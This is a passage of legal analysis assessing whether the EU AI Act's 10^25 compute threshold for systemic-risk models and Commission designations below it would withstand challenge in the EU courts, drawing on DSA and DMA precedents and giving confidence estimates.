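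These criticisms work better as policy arguments than as grounds for annulment. In *Amazon*, the closest precedent, the General Court asked only whether the threshold was manifestly inappropriate, and accepted that large marketplaces might be safer than small ones. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the AI Act's approach as an abstract assessment of risk, in which the legislature and the Commission define the levels and criteria in advance. The DSA's threshold also rests on such an assessment. The AI Act's is easier to defend because a provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold and designate dangerous models below it. Carey's point about legal certainty is stronger against the phrase "high-impact capabilities" than against a figure that a developer can calculate.

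The provider's best precedent is again the Meta and TikTok fee ruling, which struck down a size-based calculation. But that ruling concerned the form of the Commission's act, whereas the legislature itself wrote the 10^25 figure into Article 51.

AI model providers could have difficulty getting the question into court. Zalando and Amazon each received a designation decision that they could challenge. A model above the threshold gets its status directly from the Act, without any decision. To argue that Article 51 is invalid, its provider would have to challenge either the rejection of its rebuttal arguments or an enforcement decision. If the Commission's cross-appeal in the Amazon case concerns this type of argument and succeeds, an early challenge would be even harder.

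The threshold will probably survive a legal challenge (about 90% confidence), though years of inaction by the Commission could change that. If the Commission kept the number despite strong evidence that it no longer identified advanced models, a provider would have a better argument against the failure to amend it than against the original choice.

A designation below the threshold is more vulnerable because the Commission cannot rely on a presumption about the model's capabilities. The closest precedent is the Marketplace ruling, which requires concrete reasons based on current facts. The best precedent for the Commission is *Zalando*, since a provider that withheld its test results could not expect to benefit from their absence. Lexxion's *Rebutting the gatekeeper status* notes that the first six gatekeeper designations, covering 22 services, all relied on the numerical presumption and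 none on the DMA's qualitative alternative. The Commission may be just as cautious with AI models. But it has the means to build a case, including the power to evaluate models itself and, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The Commission would probably win a dispute over a model it had designated after testing (about 60% confidence). If it had relied mainly on published benchmark scores or the number of business users, the provider would be more likely to win.
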